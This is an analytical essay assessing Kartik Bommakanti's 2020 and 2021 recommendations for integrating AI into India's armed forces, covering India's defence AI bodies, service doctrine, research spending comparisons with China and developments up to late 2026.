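# Kartik Bommakanti's recommendations for integrating AI into India's armed forces

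## Kartik Bommakanti and India's defence AI bodies

Kartik Bommakanti is a defence analyst and a Senior Fellow in the Strategic Studies Programme of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. According to ORF, Bommakanti specialises in the military use of space and also works on emerging technologies and on how states coerce one another with and without nuclear weapons. In 2020 and 2021, Bommakanti argued that India was putting far less effort than China into military artificial intelligence (AI), and that India's armed services had not set out in writing what the AI they already used was for.

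Bommakanti makes most of that argument in two texts. *A.I. in the Chinese Military* (Bommakanti, 2020), published by ORF in February 2020, surveys what China's forces were doing with AI and ends with recommendations for India on science funding, institutions, industry and defence research. Most of its figures stop at 2018. *AI in the Indian Armed Services* (Bommakanti, 2021), in the summer 2021 issue of the *CLAWS Journal*, compares the Indian services' doctrine (their official principles for how to fight) with the drones and robots they already operate.

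*Emerging Technologies and India's Defence Preparedness* (Bommakanti, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) covers four technologies in four separately written sections. Bommakanti and Shimona Mohan wrote the section on satellite networks, in which they propose linking satellites in several orbits to forces on the ground. Antara Vats wrote the section on AI. Because the report's suggested citation begins "Kartik Bommakanti, et al.", readers can easily mistake Vats's views on AI for Bommakanti's.

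The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) contributor page for Bommakanti lists dozens of commentaries, on subjects including Ukraine, China's nuclear forces and defence budgets, but none has AI in its title. The closest is a piece on the Indian Army's progress in digitisation. The newest article on *Kartik Bommakanti*, a page on ORF's Middle East site, is from May 2026 and concerns nuclear competition. Some of these pieces may mention AI in passing, but the two main texts are best read as his views in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The AI they discuss is mostly drones, missiles and software for sorting sensor data.

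### Why the 2020 paper starts from China

China is militarily stronger than India, and the two countries share a disputed boundary. China also had an official account of where AI fits in the history of war, which India lacked. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides modern warfare into three stages. The first, mechanisation, is the age of engines, tanks and aircraft. The second, "informationised" warfare, links those machines through networks, so that a sensor in one place can guide a precision weapon in another. The third, "intelligentised" warfare, adds AI to weapons, networks and command. Bommakanti reports the Chinese view that a state is likely to fall behind militarily if it fails to build on each stage in turn.

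The PLA's vocabulary developed over about 25 years. In 1993 its guideline was to win local wars using advanced technology. By 2004 the phrase was local wars under conditions of "informationization", and the 2015 defence white paper still referred to winning "informationised local wars". AI became a priority in 2017. In July China's State Council issued a national plan to reach a high level of AI by 2020, lead in at least a few AI technologies by 2025, and hold a leading position across the whole field by 2030. In October President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up the development of an intelligent military.

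It isn't quite clear that intelligentisation is a separate third stage. Some Chinese officials describe it as a successor to mechanisation and informationisation, some as a mixture of both, and one official definition makes it a component of informationisation, alongside digital equipment and networks. Bommakanti argues that intelligentisation and informationisation can't be separated, because AI needs the networks and data that informationisation provides. That seems right, and it means that skipping ahead to intelligentisation would be hard. In 2019, the PLA's leaders considered even their own mechanisation and informationisation incomplete.

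The main military claim for AI is that it lets a force act faster than its opponent. Chinese strategists describe combat as a cycle of observation, judgment, decision and action, much like the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) of the American strategist John Boyd. For example, a drone spots a column of vehicles, an officer works out whose they are, a commander chooses a response, and a battery fires. The side that completes this cycle faster can act while its opponent is still reacting to a situation that has already changed. AI is supposed to save time at every step by merging the feeds from several sensors, picking out the likely target, and shortening the path from the sensor to a weapon that can reach it. Some Chinese writers go further and expect the cycle to become largely automatic.

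Much of the evidence for this consists of predictions. Bommakanti quotes a Chinese general, Liu Guozhi, who foresaw a "profound military revolution", and other Chinese strategists who held similar views. The most concrete evidence comes from the US, where a program named ALPHA, flying a simulated unmanned combat aircraft, defeated two veteran US fighter pilots in a simulated air battle. One simulation is weak support for a claim about whole wars, and Bommakanti cites the same research as evidence that it was still hard to build an algorithm that could cope with the randomness of a real battlefield.

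The paper also gives reasons to doubt that China would get the full benefit of AI. Chinese technologists admitted trouble in building a combat vehicle that could identify targets for itself. The Communist Party insists on "absolute leadership" over the armed forces, and referring every decision upwards may use up the time the software saves. In the conclusion, Bommakanti calls the role of AI in China's command structure "unclear and uncertain". Bommakanti also quotes another analyst's description of the defence white papers as a mixture of "policy, propaganda and description", but still relies on them, which is reasonable for judging China's intentions but much less so for judging its capabilities.

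India has reason for concern even without the strong version, though. Bommakanti argues that the PLA had already moved away from mass attacks with heavy casualties towards accurate long-range strikes, and that AI would improve those strikes. Chinese high-altitude drones flew from bases in Tibet during the 2017 stand-off between Indian and Chinese troops at Doklam. If AI improves such systems even modestly, India's older equipment loses some of its value along the boundary. By contrast, the paper describes India's own efforts as "modest, if not outrightly negligible".

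### The laboratory, the task force and the 2019 order

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR), in Bengaluru, dates from October 1986 and belongs to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's main military research body. According to DRDO's *Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR)*, the centre's researchers began with AI, robotics, cognition and control systems. In November 2000, CAIR absorbed radar laboratory groups that worked on command systems, military communications and the secrecy of those communications.

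The name of the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR) is a little misleading, because its work extends beyond those fields. According to DRDO, its charter includes keeping up with basic AI research and adapting it for military use, designing tactical command systems, and securing communications and information. The laboratory is meant to deliver finished systems to the forces and pass technology on to Indian industry. DRDO says it has over 349 staff, including more than 188 scientists.

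CAIR's work includes both military and medical projects. Indian Defence Industries' *Defence in Parliament* (2019) reported a minister's statement that CAIR had received approval for a project worth 73.9 crore (739 million) rupees to apply AI to signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of an adversary's transmissions. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) lists ATMAN AI, software that CAIR developed to look for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022) names CAIR and two newer DRDO laboratories in the field, one for AI and one for cognitive technology.

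In February 2018, the Ministry of Defence appointed a task force to study what AI meant for national security. Its chairman was N. Chandrasekaran, who heads Tata Sons, the holding company of the Tata group. Force, an Indian defence magazine, put the membership at 18. Members included the National Cyber Security Coordinator, officers from the army, navy and air force, the head of the state-owned electronics company BEL, and people from the space agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, universities and think tanks.

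One of the think-tank members was R. Shashank Reddy of Carnegie India. In a March piece for the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Reddy complained that a separate report on AI had treated national security in a "perfunctory manner". Reddy supposed that its drafters were leaving the subject to the defence group, which made the group's recommendations more important.

Chandrasekaran's task force gave its final report to the defence minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, on 30 June 2018, according to NDTV's *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018). The government summarised the main recommendations in a March 2022 reply to Parliament, which is reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects*. The task force wanted the ministry to make AI part of defence strategy and to create two new bodies, a council and a project agency. It asked for a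 data management office with an officer in charge, larger data centres and a shared network of test beds. It also called for rules for working with industry and start-ups, including on intellectual property, and for AI courses at every defence training centre. It proposed funding AI activities with 1,000 crore rupees a year for five years.

On 8 February 2019, the Ministry of Defence issued an order, *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019), that created the two bodies. It also required every organisation under the ministry to build AI into its strategy and the training centres to offer courses.

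The defence minister chairs the Defence AI Council, the senior body. Its members include the three service chiefs, the defence secretary, the head of DRDO, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and representatives of industry and universities. The council gives strategic direction, deals with data-sharing problems, advises on partnerships with industry, and reviews whether the forces use AI ethically and safely. The order calls for it to meet twice a year, and more often if needed.

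The Defence AI Project Agency does the practical work. Its chairman is the secretary of the Department of Defence Production, the part of the ministry responsible for making equipment, and its members come from the service headquarters, DRDO, the state-owned defence companies, universities and private industry. The Agency chooses a common set of software tools and writes standards for AI projects. It reviews which uses of AI should come first and checks that projects arrive on time and on budget. Projects receive money as they reach their milestones. The Agency also makes policy on intellectual property and on contracts with companies.

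The secretary for defence production heads the Agency and is also member secretary of the Council. This links the two bodies, but it also means that the head of the Agency already has a department to run. On paper, both bodies had wide duties and very senior people.

For five years, the order gave the Agency 100 crore rupees a year (one billion rupees, or about 14 million US dollars at the time) and told each of the three service headquarters to earmark another 100 crore a year for developing AI applications. The total of 400 crore a year was less than half the 1,000 crore that the task force had proposed. The services' 300 crore was to come out of their existing annual allocations, so it mainly redirected defence spending rather than adding to it. The order allowed the Council to adjust the sums.

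Writers on the subject often get these figures wrong. Some secondary sources give 100 crore as the total for all five years, but the order provided five times that for the Agency alone. In the 2023 report by Bommakanti and colleagues, Vats gives the Council an annual budget of 1,000 crore. The task force had requested that amount, but the ministry did not adopt it, and the order set aside no budget for the Council. In an August 2022 statement published by the Press Information Bureau, the government said the Department of Defence Production had earmarked 100 crore "per year" for AI projects, in line with the order.

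All of this was in place a year before Bommakanti's paper on China appeared. In the paper's main text, Bommakanti discusses CAIR and complains that its funding is hard to establish, but does not mention the task force, the Council or the Agency. The omission matters because Bommakanti recommends that India create a government-driven public organisation for AI and a military research institute on a Chinese model. Neither would simply duplicate the Council or the Agency, since the public organisation would raise public awareness of AI across all sectors and the institute would do research. But the Agency's remit over standards, projects and industry is close enough to these proposals that a reader in 2020 would have wanted to know whether Bommakanti thought the Agency inadequate, thought it too new to judge, or had not considered it.

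## Military doctrine and organisation as barriers to adoption

In the 2021 article, Bommakanti examines whether the written doctrine of India's armed services was an obstacle to military AI. He describes doctrine as teaching officers general principles while leaving them free to improvise in a particular battle. He concludes that doctrine had fallen behind practice.

Bommakanti lists fundamental, operational and technological doctrine, but does not define the last. Fundamental doctrine can be very abstract, and he accepts that it can mostly ignore technology, as the Air Force maintained in a 1997 text. He implies that operational doctrine should follow new equipment more closely, but finds that in India it tends to mirror fundamental doctrine.

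Bommakanti never says which type each document belongs to. The Air Force text he examines is titled *Basic Doctrine*. If "basic" means "fundamental", then by his own account it should contain little about technology.

The Army's 2018 *Land Warfare Doctrine* discusses AI the most. In it, the Army promises to modernise for a "techno-centric combat environment", which it thinks a revolution in AI and other technologies is likely to create in future conflicts. Bommakanti objects to the future tense and to the word "revolution". In his view, the Army was treating technology it already had as a distant prospect, since it already flew surveillance drones, which he counts as a partial form of AI.

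The Air Force's 2012 doctrine covers the strengths and limits of "remotely piloted aircraft" but never uses the term AI. Bommakanti considers this the most realistic treatment among the four doctrines. The Navy's doctrine, which he dates to 2016, has nothing on AI or unmanned craft of any sort, though the Navy was flying several squadrons of drones by the time he wrote. The joint doctrine for all three services doesn't mention AI either.

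Bommakanti harshly criticises the four documents for "indifference", misunderstanding and "historical amnesia". This criticism does not fit easily with his remarks on the individual services. He faults the Army for exaggerating AI but credits it with going further than the others, and he praises the Air Force's realism while including it in the general charge of neglect. He seems to want a doctrine that defines AI, separates semi-autonomous systems from autonomous ones, and sets out for commanders what each can do, which none of the four documents did.

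### How much of the gap depends on the definition

Bommakanti's history of Indian military AI begins in the early 1970s with the KD2R5, an American target drone that Indian anti-aircraft gunners used for practice. He calls the drone, which flew on an autopilot under radio control, a "rudimentary form of AI". A later target drone, the Chukar II, could continue automatically if it lost its command link. He also mentions naval engineers who adapted Russian missiles to accept data from German gyroscopes, which he describes more cautiously as a form of automation.

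This definition is very broad. A simple autopilot holds a course by following fixed rules. It doesn't learn from data, recognise a target or choose between plans, and if it counts as AI, then so does the autopilot of an airliner from the same period. A remotely piloted aircraft is closer to AI, since it may fly a route alone, but a person still does most of the interpretation and makes all the decisions.

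If AI means software that learns, recognises things or plans, most of Bommakanti's examples do not count as AI, and he comes close to conceding this. He criticises a serving officer for calling the Army's use of AI "inevitable", as though it had not begun, but accepts that the officer was right about how far machine learning had spread. He also quotes Lieutenant General R.S. Panwar as saying that in India "the power of AI has hardly been exploited in defence applications". Panwar added that the Army's bomb-disposal robots had no strong AI component. If Panwar is right, the Army had good reason to write about AI as a future development.

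Some of the gap between doctrine and practice remains. The Navy's failure to mention unmanned aircraft was a real omission, however the aircraft are classified. The Air Force had ordered Israeli Harpy and Harop weapons, which detect, track and destroy enemy radars. They would count as autonomous even on a strict definition if they do all this without a human decision. In 2019 the Navy had also invited bids for a laboratory to apply AI and machine learning to its combat management system. The contract involved setting up equipment and training staff for four months, so it was a beginning at most. On the narrower definition, Indian doctrine in 2021 lagged well behind the use of drones and only slightly behind the use of AI.

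The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is more useful than the long history. Bommakanti's examples are the American Predator drone, which can fly itself to a destination but needs an operator to release its weapons, and Israel's Iron Dome, which can fire at an incoming missile without human intervention. An officer in charge of either needs to know who is responsible for the decision to fire, and doctrine could specify this without first defining AI.

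His claim that AI is "evolutionary" rather than "revolutionary" is weaker. He relies partly on a dictionary definition, arguing that AI is an emerging technology, that "emerging" means appearing gradually, and that AI therefore can't be a revolution. But the word describes how a technology arrives, and the Army was writing about how AI might change warfare. Aircraft developed over decades and still transformed war. Bommakanti's other reason is that AI has existed in some form for many years, as with DART, the American program that helped plan the movement of equipment to Saudi Arabia before the 1991 Gulf War. That is true, but a technology can exist for a long time with limited abilities before it becomes important. In the 2020 paper, Bommakanti himself called AI a "disruptive technology" that requires companies to change entrenched habits of work.

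Bommakanti attributes the lag in doctrine to confused thinking about what AI is, and notes that the uses and limits of machine learning and related techniques were still uncertain. He also cites India's nuclear weapons as a precedent. India had a nuclear capability by about 1990 and tested weapons in 1998, but did not publish a draft nuclear doctrine until 1999 or an official one until 2003. The parallel shows that India's doctrine had lagged behind its capability before, but it doesn't explain much. India developed its nuclear capability in secret and could hardly publish rules for weapons it did not admit to having, whereas it bought its drones fairly openly.

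Bommakanti recommends that each service update its doctrine periodically, and that the joint doctrine set out how AI applies to missions, command and control, logistics and weapons. This is sensible and cheap. But his own evidence suggests that a lack of doctrine is not much of a barrier to adoption, since the services bought drones for decades without one. A more likely problem is that each service buys the systems that suit it, and officers receive little guidance on when to trust them.

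### The two organisations Bommakanti proposed

In his 2020 paper, Bommakanti proposes that the government create a public organisation for AI, with raising awareness across all sectors among its main jobs. He bases this on a June 2018 discussion paper by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, which found little awareness of AI, high costs and a lack of basic research. He also wants a state-supported research centre like Japan's Artificial Intelligence Research Center.

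For the armed forces, Bommakanti recommends an Indian equivalent of China's National Innovation Institute of Defence Technology, which he places under a national defence university. He describes the proposal in one sentence and does not give a budget, a research programme or an account of how the institute would relate to the laboratories India already had.

The Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency supervise work that others do, and neither has its own laboratory. A new institute would overlap more with DRDO, whose CAIR laboratory already worked on military AI. To justify it, Bommakanti would need to show that DRDO could not do the work. His evidence is that DRDO's adoption of AI was at a "nascent stage" and that CAIR's funding and progress were hard to establish. Those are reasons to make CAIR publish more and perhaps to give it more money. A new institute might well have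 to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

The public organisation would probably do little for the armed forces since, according to Bommakanti's 2021 article, India's military leaders and most retired officers already recognised the importance of AI.

China is also an awkward model, for reasons given in the 2020 paper. In the reforms that began in 2015, the PLA replaced seven military regions with five theatre commands, each putting the forces in its area under one operational commander. Bommakanti expects AI to change command gradually, with software first assisting decisions, then enabling them, and finally some weapons making decisions themselves. Each step requires leaders to give up a little more control. He thinks the Communist Party's "absolute leadership" works against this, especially in wartime. He also sees a benefit, because leaders who insist on control are less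 likely to rely too heavily on machines.

The argument is plausible, but Bommakanti doesn't cite an exercise or operation in which central control slowed an AI system down. Central control could also speed adoption, since leaders who distrust their officers might welcome software that gathers every sensor feed in one place and lets them supervise a distant battle directly. Either way, India could copy a Chinese research institute without copying the Party's hold on the army, so the warning is mostly a reason not to assume that China's spending will turn into fighting power.

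India has nearly the opposite problem. Its army, navy and air force have each kept much control over their own affairs, and the government has struggled to put them under common commanders. In his introduction to *A Decade of Defence Reforms Under Modi*, an essay collection he edited, Bommakanti (2024) described the Air Force's resistance to the planned theatre commands. The Air Force did not want to hand aircraft and personnel to a commander who might come from the Army or the Navy. It argued that it had too few aircraft to divide up, and that air power does not separate neatly into strategic, tactical and defensive parts. Bommakanti judged that the government had found this persuasive and appeared to have given way.

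Bommakanti concluded that India had made headway on defence reform but still faced constraints. He was not writing about AI, but the conclusion affects his 2021 argument that the joint doctrine would need updating as cooperation grew and integrated commands took shape. If those commands stall, the services will be under less pressure to agree on a common doctrine and to make their software work together. Still, the Air Force's objection has some merit. A small fleet that can move between fronts may be worth more than one divided among regional commanders, and the services can share data before they are placed under a joint commander.

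In 2020 Bommakanti thought the PLA would probably put AI under its Strategic Support Force, which handled space, cyber and electronic warfare. By 2024, according to Atul Kumar's chapter in Bommakanti's collection, the PLA had split that force into three. Kumar also found that the PLA's ground army was reluctant to give up functions to the other services, so rivalry between services is not unique to India.

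### Doctrine and the two AI bodies by late 2026

On 23 October 2026, Defence Minister Rajnath Singh released a new *Land Warfare Doctrine* for the Army, replacing the 2018 text that Bommakanti had criticised. *Army set to adopt new Land Warfare Doctrine* (Rana, 2026) lists earlier editions from 1998, 2004 and 2018. The editions therefore came about six, fourteen and eight years apart, which is slow for a subject that changes as quickly as AI.

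Two days before the release, Rana predicted that AI and unmanned platforms would play a growing part in surveillance, targeting and decision-making, but this was a forecast about warfare, not a quotation from the doctrine. In his speech at the release, Singh urged commanders to speed up work on AI, autonomous systems and data analytics, according to the Daily Pioneer's *Rajnath unveils land warfare doctrine at Army conference* (2026). The newspaper describes the doctrine only as an "overarching framework" for future conflicts. It is therefore too early to credit the Army with fixing the faults Bommakanti found. His findings on the Air Force and the Navy apply to the editions he read and may not hold for anything those services have issued since.

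A doctrine for one service is different from a doctrine for defence AI as a whole. In January 2026, a former Vice Chief of the Army argued in The Week's *Thinking faster in future wars* that India still had no clearly articulated doctrine of the second kind, despite the Council and the Agency. He wanted it to settle where humans must keep absolute control, how the forces test systems before deploying them, and who is responsible for the harm when one fails. He thought India's main problem was institutional and rejected the idea that the country was a technological laggard. In May, Amita Pilania, writing for the Centre for Land Warfare Studies (CLAWS), also called on India to define a clear doctrinal position, including internal red lines.

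India does have other documents on military AI. In October 2024, the Chief of Defence Staff and the head of DRDO launched a framework for evaluating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, lists its five principles as reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The joint defence staff's 2025 roadmap of technologies the forces want over the next 15 years also includes uses for AI. Neither document tells commanders how to fight with AI systems, which is the purpose of doctrine.

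The 2024 framework has limited force. Gowri finds that India's rules for defence AI depend on organisations' internal practices, with no penalties for those that ignore them. Pilania wants the framework to become a working certification system. At the United Nations in October 2026, India still described its safeguards as under development, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026).

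Bommakanti's complaint that practice had moved ahead of doctrine fits 2025 better than it fitted 2021. CLAWS quotes Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni as saying that the Army used 23 applications during Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against targets in Pakistan in May 2025, with AI combining data from many sensors in real time. Even people who don't count a target drone as AI would probably accept this use as AI.

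The record of the Council and the Agency is harder to judge. The best-known result is the more than 75 products that Pilania credits to CAIR and DRDO's newer AI laboratory, but the ministry was already using the figure of 75 at an exhibition in July 2022, so it is a poor measure of progress since then. In a reply in March 2022, the government said that state-owned defence companies had completed 26 of 61 AI projects. Some of these products and projects might have been completed without the Agency, and finished ones may never reach soldiers.

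Better evidence would be how often the Council has met and how much of its money the Agency has spent. The Council's founding order called for two meetings a year. Gowri, Pilania and the former Vice Chief give neither figure. Pilania repeats only the annual sum the government earmarks, and earmarked money can go unspent.

The Council and the Agency exist largely to stop organisations from developing AI separately, yet Gowri wrote in 2025 that all of India's defence and intelligence organisations were doing so. This suggests that coordination has fallen short. Gowri gives no examples, and "all" may be too strong, but Pilania and the former Vice Chief raise similar worries about fragmentation. Seven years should have been enough for two such senior bodies to make a visible difference.

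In October 2026, the Indian company Sarvam announced an agreement with the tri-service headquarters of the Integrated Defence Staff to carry out AI projects for the Army, Navy and Air Force (IANS, *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects*, 2026). The agreement is only a memorandum of understanding, but it gives the three services a common supplier while the dispute over theatre commands continues.

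## Research, industry, skills and data

Most of the recommendations in the 2020 paper concern India's civilian economy rather than its armed forces. Bommakanti argues that military AI depends on civilian science and industry, because much of the technology has both civilian and military uses. For example, software that recognises people walking into a shop can also help a drone look for terrorists. If a country has few AI companies and researchers, its armed forces will have little civilian technology to adapt.

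Bommakanti again uses China as the model. In the 1990s, technology flowed mainly from the Chinese military to civilian industry, which needed the help. By the late 2010s, it mostly flowed the other way under a policy of civil-military integration. Tsinghua University was setting up a military AI laboratory under the direction of the armed forces' top command, and companies such as Huawei, Baidu and Tencent had invested heavily in AI. In 2017, President Xi Jinping said the forces should adopt only civilian technology that adds directly to "actual combat effectiveness".

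Bommakanti recommends that India spend more on basic science, strengthen its manufacturing base, and train and retain skilled people. He also calls for more AI research for defence and better collection and processing of data. He wants the government to publish what it invests in basic civilian AI research and to work more closely with a country that is good at AI, such as Japan. He gives no budget or timetable for any of this. His case rests mostly on how far India lagged behind China.

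### How large the gap was

Bommakanti puts China's total spending on research and development (R&D) at 409.2 billion dollars and India's at 50.3 billion. He describes China's spending as "roughly nine times higher", but the figures in his table give a ratio of about eight, a discrepancy that doesn't affect his argument. China also had a little over seven times as many researchers as India.

Bommakanti's table may overstate what India's R&D spending can buy abroad. Suri (2025), in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, puts that spending at about 0.6 percent of GDP. India's economy was worth roughly 2.7 trillion dollars in 2018, so that share would come to about 16 billion dollars, a third of the figure in the table. Most likely, UBS, the bank whose research Bommakanti used, adjusted for India's lower prices. That adjustment is fair for comparing Indian and Chinese spending on salaries,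 but India buys its advanced chips abroad at world prices, so China's advantage in buying chips was probably much larger than eight to one.

Both totals also cover all of science. Bommakanti has no figure for India's spending on AI research, and suggests that the general totals may be the best available guide to the two countries' relative strength in AI.

Bommakanti writes that China spends almost 8.5 billion dollars on AI, but this figure is shaky. It comes from Acharya and Arnold's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), which estimated only the Chinese government's spending on AI research in 2018. Bommakanti uses the top of their range in his main text and gives the full range in an appendix: 2.0 to 8.4 billion dollars, with "very low certainty". Acharya and Arnold summarized their estimate as a few billion dollars. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions,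 and they thought it probably wasn't dramatically outspending the US government.

Acharya and Arnold's method shows why they were cautious. For basic research, they multiplied the Chinese finance ministry's total by the share of grants from China's main science foundation that concerned AI, about 1 to 3 percent. For applied research, they read short descriptions of 594 government-funded sub-projects and found that 22 involved AI by a strict test and 85 by a generous one. After some rounding, they settled on 3 to 10 percent of the money.

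They had no such documents for defence, so they used the 308.8 billion yuan of science spending that the ministry had not itemised. They supposed that all of it might be military, though they considered this highly unlikely, and counted about 60 percent of it as R&D. They then assumed that between 1 and 10 percent of the R&D went to AI, because civilian agencies seemed to spend a similar share.

Bommakanti notes that China spent nine times as much on defence AI research as on basic civilian AI research, and concludes that Beijing sees greater value in the defence work. But the figures come from Acharya and Arnold, who assumed how much of the defence budget went to AI, so the ratio can't be used to infer the military's priorities. Their high estimates for the two categories give a ratio of nine, and their low estimates give about three. They also warned readers not to cite the component figures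 on their own.

Even so, the gap was very large. According to Suri, India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, began in 2024 with about $1.3 billion for five years. The lowest estimate of the Chinese government's spending on AI research in 2018 alone is higher.

### Robots and factories as a measure of AI

Bommakanti writes that China had installed 154,000 industrial robots as of 2018 and India 4,800, which placed India 11th in the world. These figures appear to count robots installed in a single year rather than all robots in use.

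India has since risen in the global ranking of factory robot installations but has not narrowed the gap with China. It installed a record 9,120 robots in 2024, according to *India Rises to Sixth in Global Factory Robot Installations* (2025) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), whose figures Bommakanti also used. The IFR separately reported that China installed 295,000 that year, about 32 times as many as India, as in 2018. In 2025 China installed 354,000, or 59 percent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

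Robot installations and manufacturing's share of GDP are doubtful measures of AI. A robot that welds the same joint all day needs very little AI. IFR estimates that China installs about ten times as many robots as the United States, yet Suri calls the United States "arguably the leader in AI innovation today". A company can also train language models without a factory. Bommakanti points out that manufacturing had not exceeded 18 percent of India's GDP in 30 years and had recently fallen below 15 percent, but the share in the United States was lower still, at about 11 percent.

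Bommakanti acknowledges that robotics in manufacturing is "only one indicator of potential strength in AI" and that robots able to learn from experience are much harder to build, even for China. He still considers the figures a reasonable guide to the foundation China can build on.

Bommakanti criticises NITI Aayog for treating manufacturing as a "beneficiary" of AI rather than as a foundation for it. He is probably right about drones and unmanned vehicles, which need motors, sensors and batteries in large numbers. A country that has to import these parts may end up with good software and no hardware to run it on. But NITI Aayog's view seems closer to the truth for software that sorts intelligence reports or plans the delivery of spare parts.

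Bommakanti also finds it "noteworthy" that India does not appear in a Boston Consulting Group table on how many companies use AI. The table covers only seven countries, including Austria and Switzerland but not Britain or South Korea, so India's absence probably means the consultants didn't survey companies there.

### Science, skills and the cost of failure

Suri, writing for Carnegie India, focuses on India's weaknesses in talent, data and research, and hardly mentions robots. India has very many software developers but few frontier researchers. In 2019 nearly all of its top AI researchers went abroad, though by 2022 almost 20 percent were staying. Between 2010 and 2019 India ranked fourth globally by number of AI papers but only fifteenth by citations, a rough measure of quality.

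These findings support Bommakanti's advice on skilled people much better than his own figures on robots do. Bommakanti says only that developing and retaining talent is crucial, while Suri goes further into how India might keep skilled people. One proposal is to concentrate money in four to six research centres that pay globally competitive salaries.

Bommakanti's argument for basic science relies on a 2013 remark by the chemist C.N.R. Rao that only scientifically advanced countries have made progress. His evidence from China partly supports the opposite conclusion. By his account, China spent at most 290 million dollars on basic AI research, a small fraction of its total, and caught up in military drones largely through "extensive espionage" against the United States. A government that wants quick results could conclude that it should apply discoveries made elsewhere instead of funding basic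 research.

A better argument for basic research is that it trains people. Engineers need a good scientific education to adapt foreign work, or even to copy it. China's government spent about 9.4 billion dollars on basic research across all fields in 2018, according to the finance ministry figures that Acharya and Arnold used, so its AI laboratories could recruit from a well-funded system. This is a stronger case for funding science in general, as Bommakanti recommends, than for a special fund for basic AI research.

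Bommakanti also argues that the consequences of failure are worse in India than in China, and far worse than in the United States. He thinks aversion to risk has "blighted" Indian innovation, with a few exceptions. He cites the industrialist Baba Kalyani, who argues that government should provide incentives and clear rules while companies take the risks. AI projects often fail, and Bommakanti says elsewhere in the paper that companies need to test, and sometimes fail, early. More money for science won't help much if companies are unwilling to take that risk.

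The claim is plausible, but he doesn't show how serious the consequences of failure are. It would help to know what happens to an Indian founder whose company collapses, or to an officer who backs a system that doesn't work. He also doesn't propose a way to reduce those consequences. The ministry could, for example, sign many small contracts and expect a good number of them to fail.

Bommakanti warns that *jugaad*, the Indian practice of low-cost improvisation, will not make India a leading developer of AI. He is surely right about designing advanced chips or training the largest models, but less clearly right about military equipment. He himself describes China turning obsolete T-59 tanks into unmanned vehicles, possibly as test beds for newer designs. This looks a lot like *jugaad* and seems a sensible way to learn.

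### Defence research, published figures and Japan

Bommakanti complains that CAIR's funding and the status of its projects are hard to establish. A little information was public, such as the cost of its signals intelligence project. But that figure did not show the laboratory's total budget, and he was right that outsiders could not tell what CAIR was achieving.

Bommakanti also criticises DRDO for still being at an early stage of adopting AI, but the only product he names is Muntra, an unmanned tracked vehicle with versions for reconnaissance, mine detection and surveillance. Operators drive Muntra by remote control, so it is better evidence of DRDO's work in robotics than in AI. DRDO may well have been behind, but one vehicle can't establish that, especially when the organisation keeps much of its work secret.

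Bommakanti accepts that governments withhold figures on defence research. He asks only that India be open about its data and its investment in basic civilian AI research, so that people can audit the spending and measure progress. This is a modest request and would cost little to meet. Acharya and Arnold could estimate China's civilian spending only because Chinese agencies published budgets, grants and funding calls, and Bommakanti had nothing similar for India.

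The government now publishes more about its investment in AI. Its press office, PIB, reported in October 2025 that the IndiaAI Mission had a budget of more than 10,300 crore rupees over five years and had deployed 38,000 GPUs, the processors used to train AI models. But Suri could not find an exact figure for India's total spending on AI research in early 2025. The money Suri could trace went mainly to computing and start-ups. Three centres of excellence in AI, the closest item to a research budget, were to share about 990 crore rupees over five years, or roughly 7 million dollars a year each. India had therefore made little progress on Bommakanti's advice about funding science by early 2025.

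Japan is a slightly odd choice of partner on Bommakanti's evidence. He admires its manufacturing and long experience with robots, but it comes last of the seven countries in the Boston Consulting Group table he reproduces, with 39 percent of companies active in AI compared with 85 percent in China. Japan could still be useful for sensors and robotics, and it shares India's worries about China. Bommakanti doesn't say what the two countries should build together.

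The case for research with other countries in general is stronger. Suri reports that only 16 percent of India's AI papers from 2010 to 2019 had a foreign co-author, the lowest share among the ten countries that published the most. Suri recommends joint research with the United States, Europe and Australia as well as Japan.

### What India has built since 2020

India's defence production rose from 46,429 crore rupees in 2014–15 to 178,000 crore in 2025–26, according to PIB's *The Defence Decade* (2026). Exports rose from 686 crore in 2013–14 to 38,424 crore in 2025–26. This is broadly what Bommakanti hoped for from manufacturing, but the growth began well before his paper and the totals include every kind of military equipment, so they are not evidence about AI.

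State-owned defence companies had finished 26 AI projects by March 2022, a respectable total for three years' work if the projects were substantial. In December 2024, the Army opened an AI incubation centre in Bengaluru with one of those companies, the electronics maker BEL. Bengaluru is a good location because CAIR and many of India's technology companies are there. The centre also gives the Army a place to develop its own software instead of waiting for DRDO.

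Sarvam AI, a private company from Bengaluru, builds language and speech models for Indian languages. It is one of 12 organisations that the IndiaAI Mission chose to develop Indian models. The Press Information Bureau (PIB) puts the government's support for it at 246.72 crore rupees in money and computing power.

In April 2026, Sarvam and other start-ups were in "advanced talks" with the defence ministry about a 300 crore rupee centre of excellence, according to Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources cited in the *Economic Times*. The centre would train models for surveillance, reconnaissance and decision support on Indian data, including data on terrain and climate. Its budget would equal the amount the 2019 order required the three services to set aside for AI in a single year. By early December 2026, the ministry had apparently not announced the centre's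 approval or opening.

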